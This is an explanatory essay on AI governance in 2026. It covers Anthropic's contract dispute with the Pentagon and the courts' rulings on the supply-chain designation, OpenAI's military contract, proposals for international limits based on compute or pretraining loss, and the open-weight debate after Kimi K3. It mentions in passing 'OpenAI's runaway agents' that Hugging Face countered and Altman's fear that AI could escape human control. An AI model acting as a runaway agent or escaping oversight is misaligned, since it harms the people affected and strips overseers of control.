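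In early 2026 Anthropic wanted its contract with the American military to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, and President Trump ordered the government to phase out Anthropic's products within six months, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products might endanger national security.

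The courts have disagreed about this. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

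Both sides have serious arguments. Unlike Anthropic's chief executive, the government answers to voters and courts, and an army has good reason to avoid a weapon that its supplier might restrict during a war. Anthropic's supporters can reply that governments have abused surveillance before, and that a company's refusal matters most when other checks are weak. A developer keeps control over a model it offers as a service, which makes the service safer than an open release when criminals try to use it, but an army using the model can see that control as a threat.

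After Anthropic's refusal, Altman announced on 27 February that OpenAI had a contract with the Pentagon, and said that it included the same two principles. OpenAI has published only extracts from the contract. Under one of them, its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance". A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that the word "intentionally" let the government do almost anything and call it a mistake. Altman reportedly told his staff that the defence secretary would have the final say over how the military used the technology. In 2016 he had told The New Yorker that there were "some things we will never do with the Department of Defense".

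The case also complicates Davidson and colleagues' proposal that governments buy from several suppliers. A government that does so is safer from one supplier's secret loyalties, but it can also more easily replace a supplier that refuses its requests. With a strong enough open-weight model, it would not need any company's agreement.

### What an international body could measure

Altman has also suggested that no single country should write the rules. In a 2023 television interview that The New Atlantis quotes, he imagined representatives of major governments and trusted international institutions agreeing on a document that sets out what AI systems should and should not do. Developers would then follow it.

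The magazine's essay compares this to an imagined summit in 1712, when Thomas Newcomen's steam engine had just drained its first coal mine. Newcomen invites Queen Anne, Louis XIV, Peter the Great and a representative sample of peasants to decide how people should use his machine. The guests would hardly have had equal voices, and none of them could have foreseen the industrial revolution. The essay argues that democratic deliberation is slow and works best on problems people have already seen.

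This is a strong objection to settling the whole future of AI at one meeting. It is weaker against a body with a narrower job, such as checking that nobody trains a model above an agreed limit. But such a body needs something to measure, and computing power, the obvious choice, is becoming less useful. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user backslashN called Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If better algorithms let developers train powerful models on less hardware, smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan had spoken only of most Claude models, so the strongest may have taken more computing power.

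Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. Each laboratory would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response, but warned that the measure has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, it leaves out the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

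Outsiders would also have to trust the numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three more measurements of how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to host independent evaluators and let them check these measurements. An international inspector would need similar access in every country that can build advanced AI, including China.

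### Open weights after Kimi K3

When Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July 2026, some American officials called for restrictions on access to Chinese models. Their new worry was that Americans might come to depend on a rival country's AI, and nobody could withdraw a model once people had downloaded it. According to Politis, investors and start-up founders warned that restrictions would make American firms less competitive.

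Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Google opposed restrictions in their joint letter. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that some signatories wanted American companies to release more models of their own so that customers would not switch to cheaper Chinese ones. Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that neither signed the letter nor publicly supported it. The company argues that more capable models need stronger safeguards and closer oversight, and it has never released an open-weight model. Amodei had warned in June that Mythos could do great damage to banks and infrastructure in the wrong hands.

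Both companies have a commercial interest in the principle they defend, since Nvidia profits from open models and Anthropic from closed ones. This is a reason to examine their arguments more closely, but not to dismiss them.

Restricting access inside the United States would also have done little about the danger Amodei described, because Moonshot could still have published its model and criminals could still have downloaded it. The rules would mainly have affected people who obey the law, including defenders such as Hugging Face, which used a Chinese model against OpenAI's runaway agents. The government decided against a ban, and on this point the signatories had the better case. Whether an American company should release the parameters of its own strongest model is a separate question, because that would give attackers something they could not already download.

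Altman used the dispute to renew his old warning, telling an interviewer in August that he feared a handful of companies or people would control AI and nobody else would have a say. He also worried that AI might escape human control, but thought that fear of this could itself concentrate power, because frightened people might hand control to whoever promised to protect them. This concern is reasonable, since governments have often kept powers they gained in emergencies.

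The same applies to OpenAI. Its strongest models are still closed, and its open-weight ones are a year old. Altman answers that a service can give everyone access to AI, which is true as long as OpenAI keeps offering it. In 2015 he wanted many people to have AIs strong enough to restrain any AI that went wrong, but customers who depend on a company for their AI would struggle to restrain that company.
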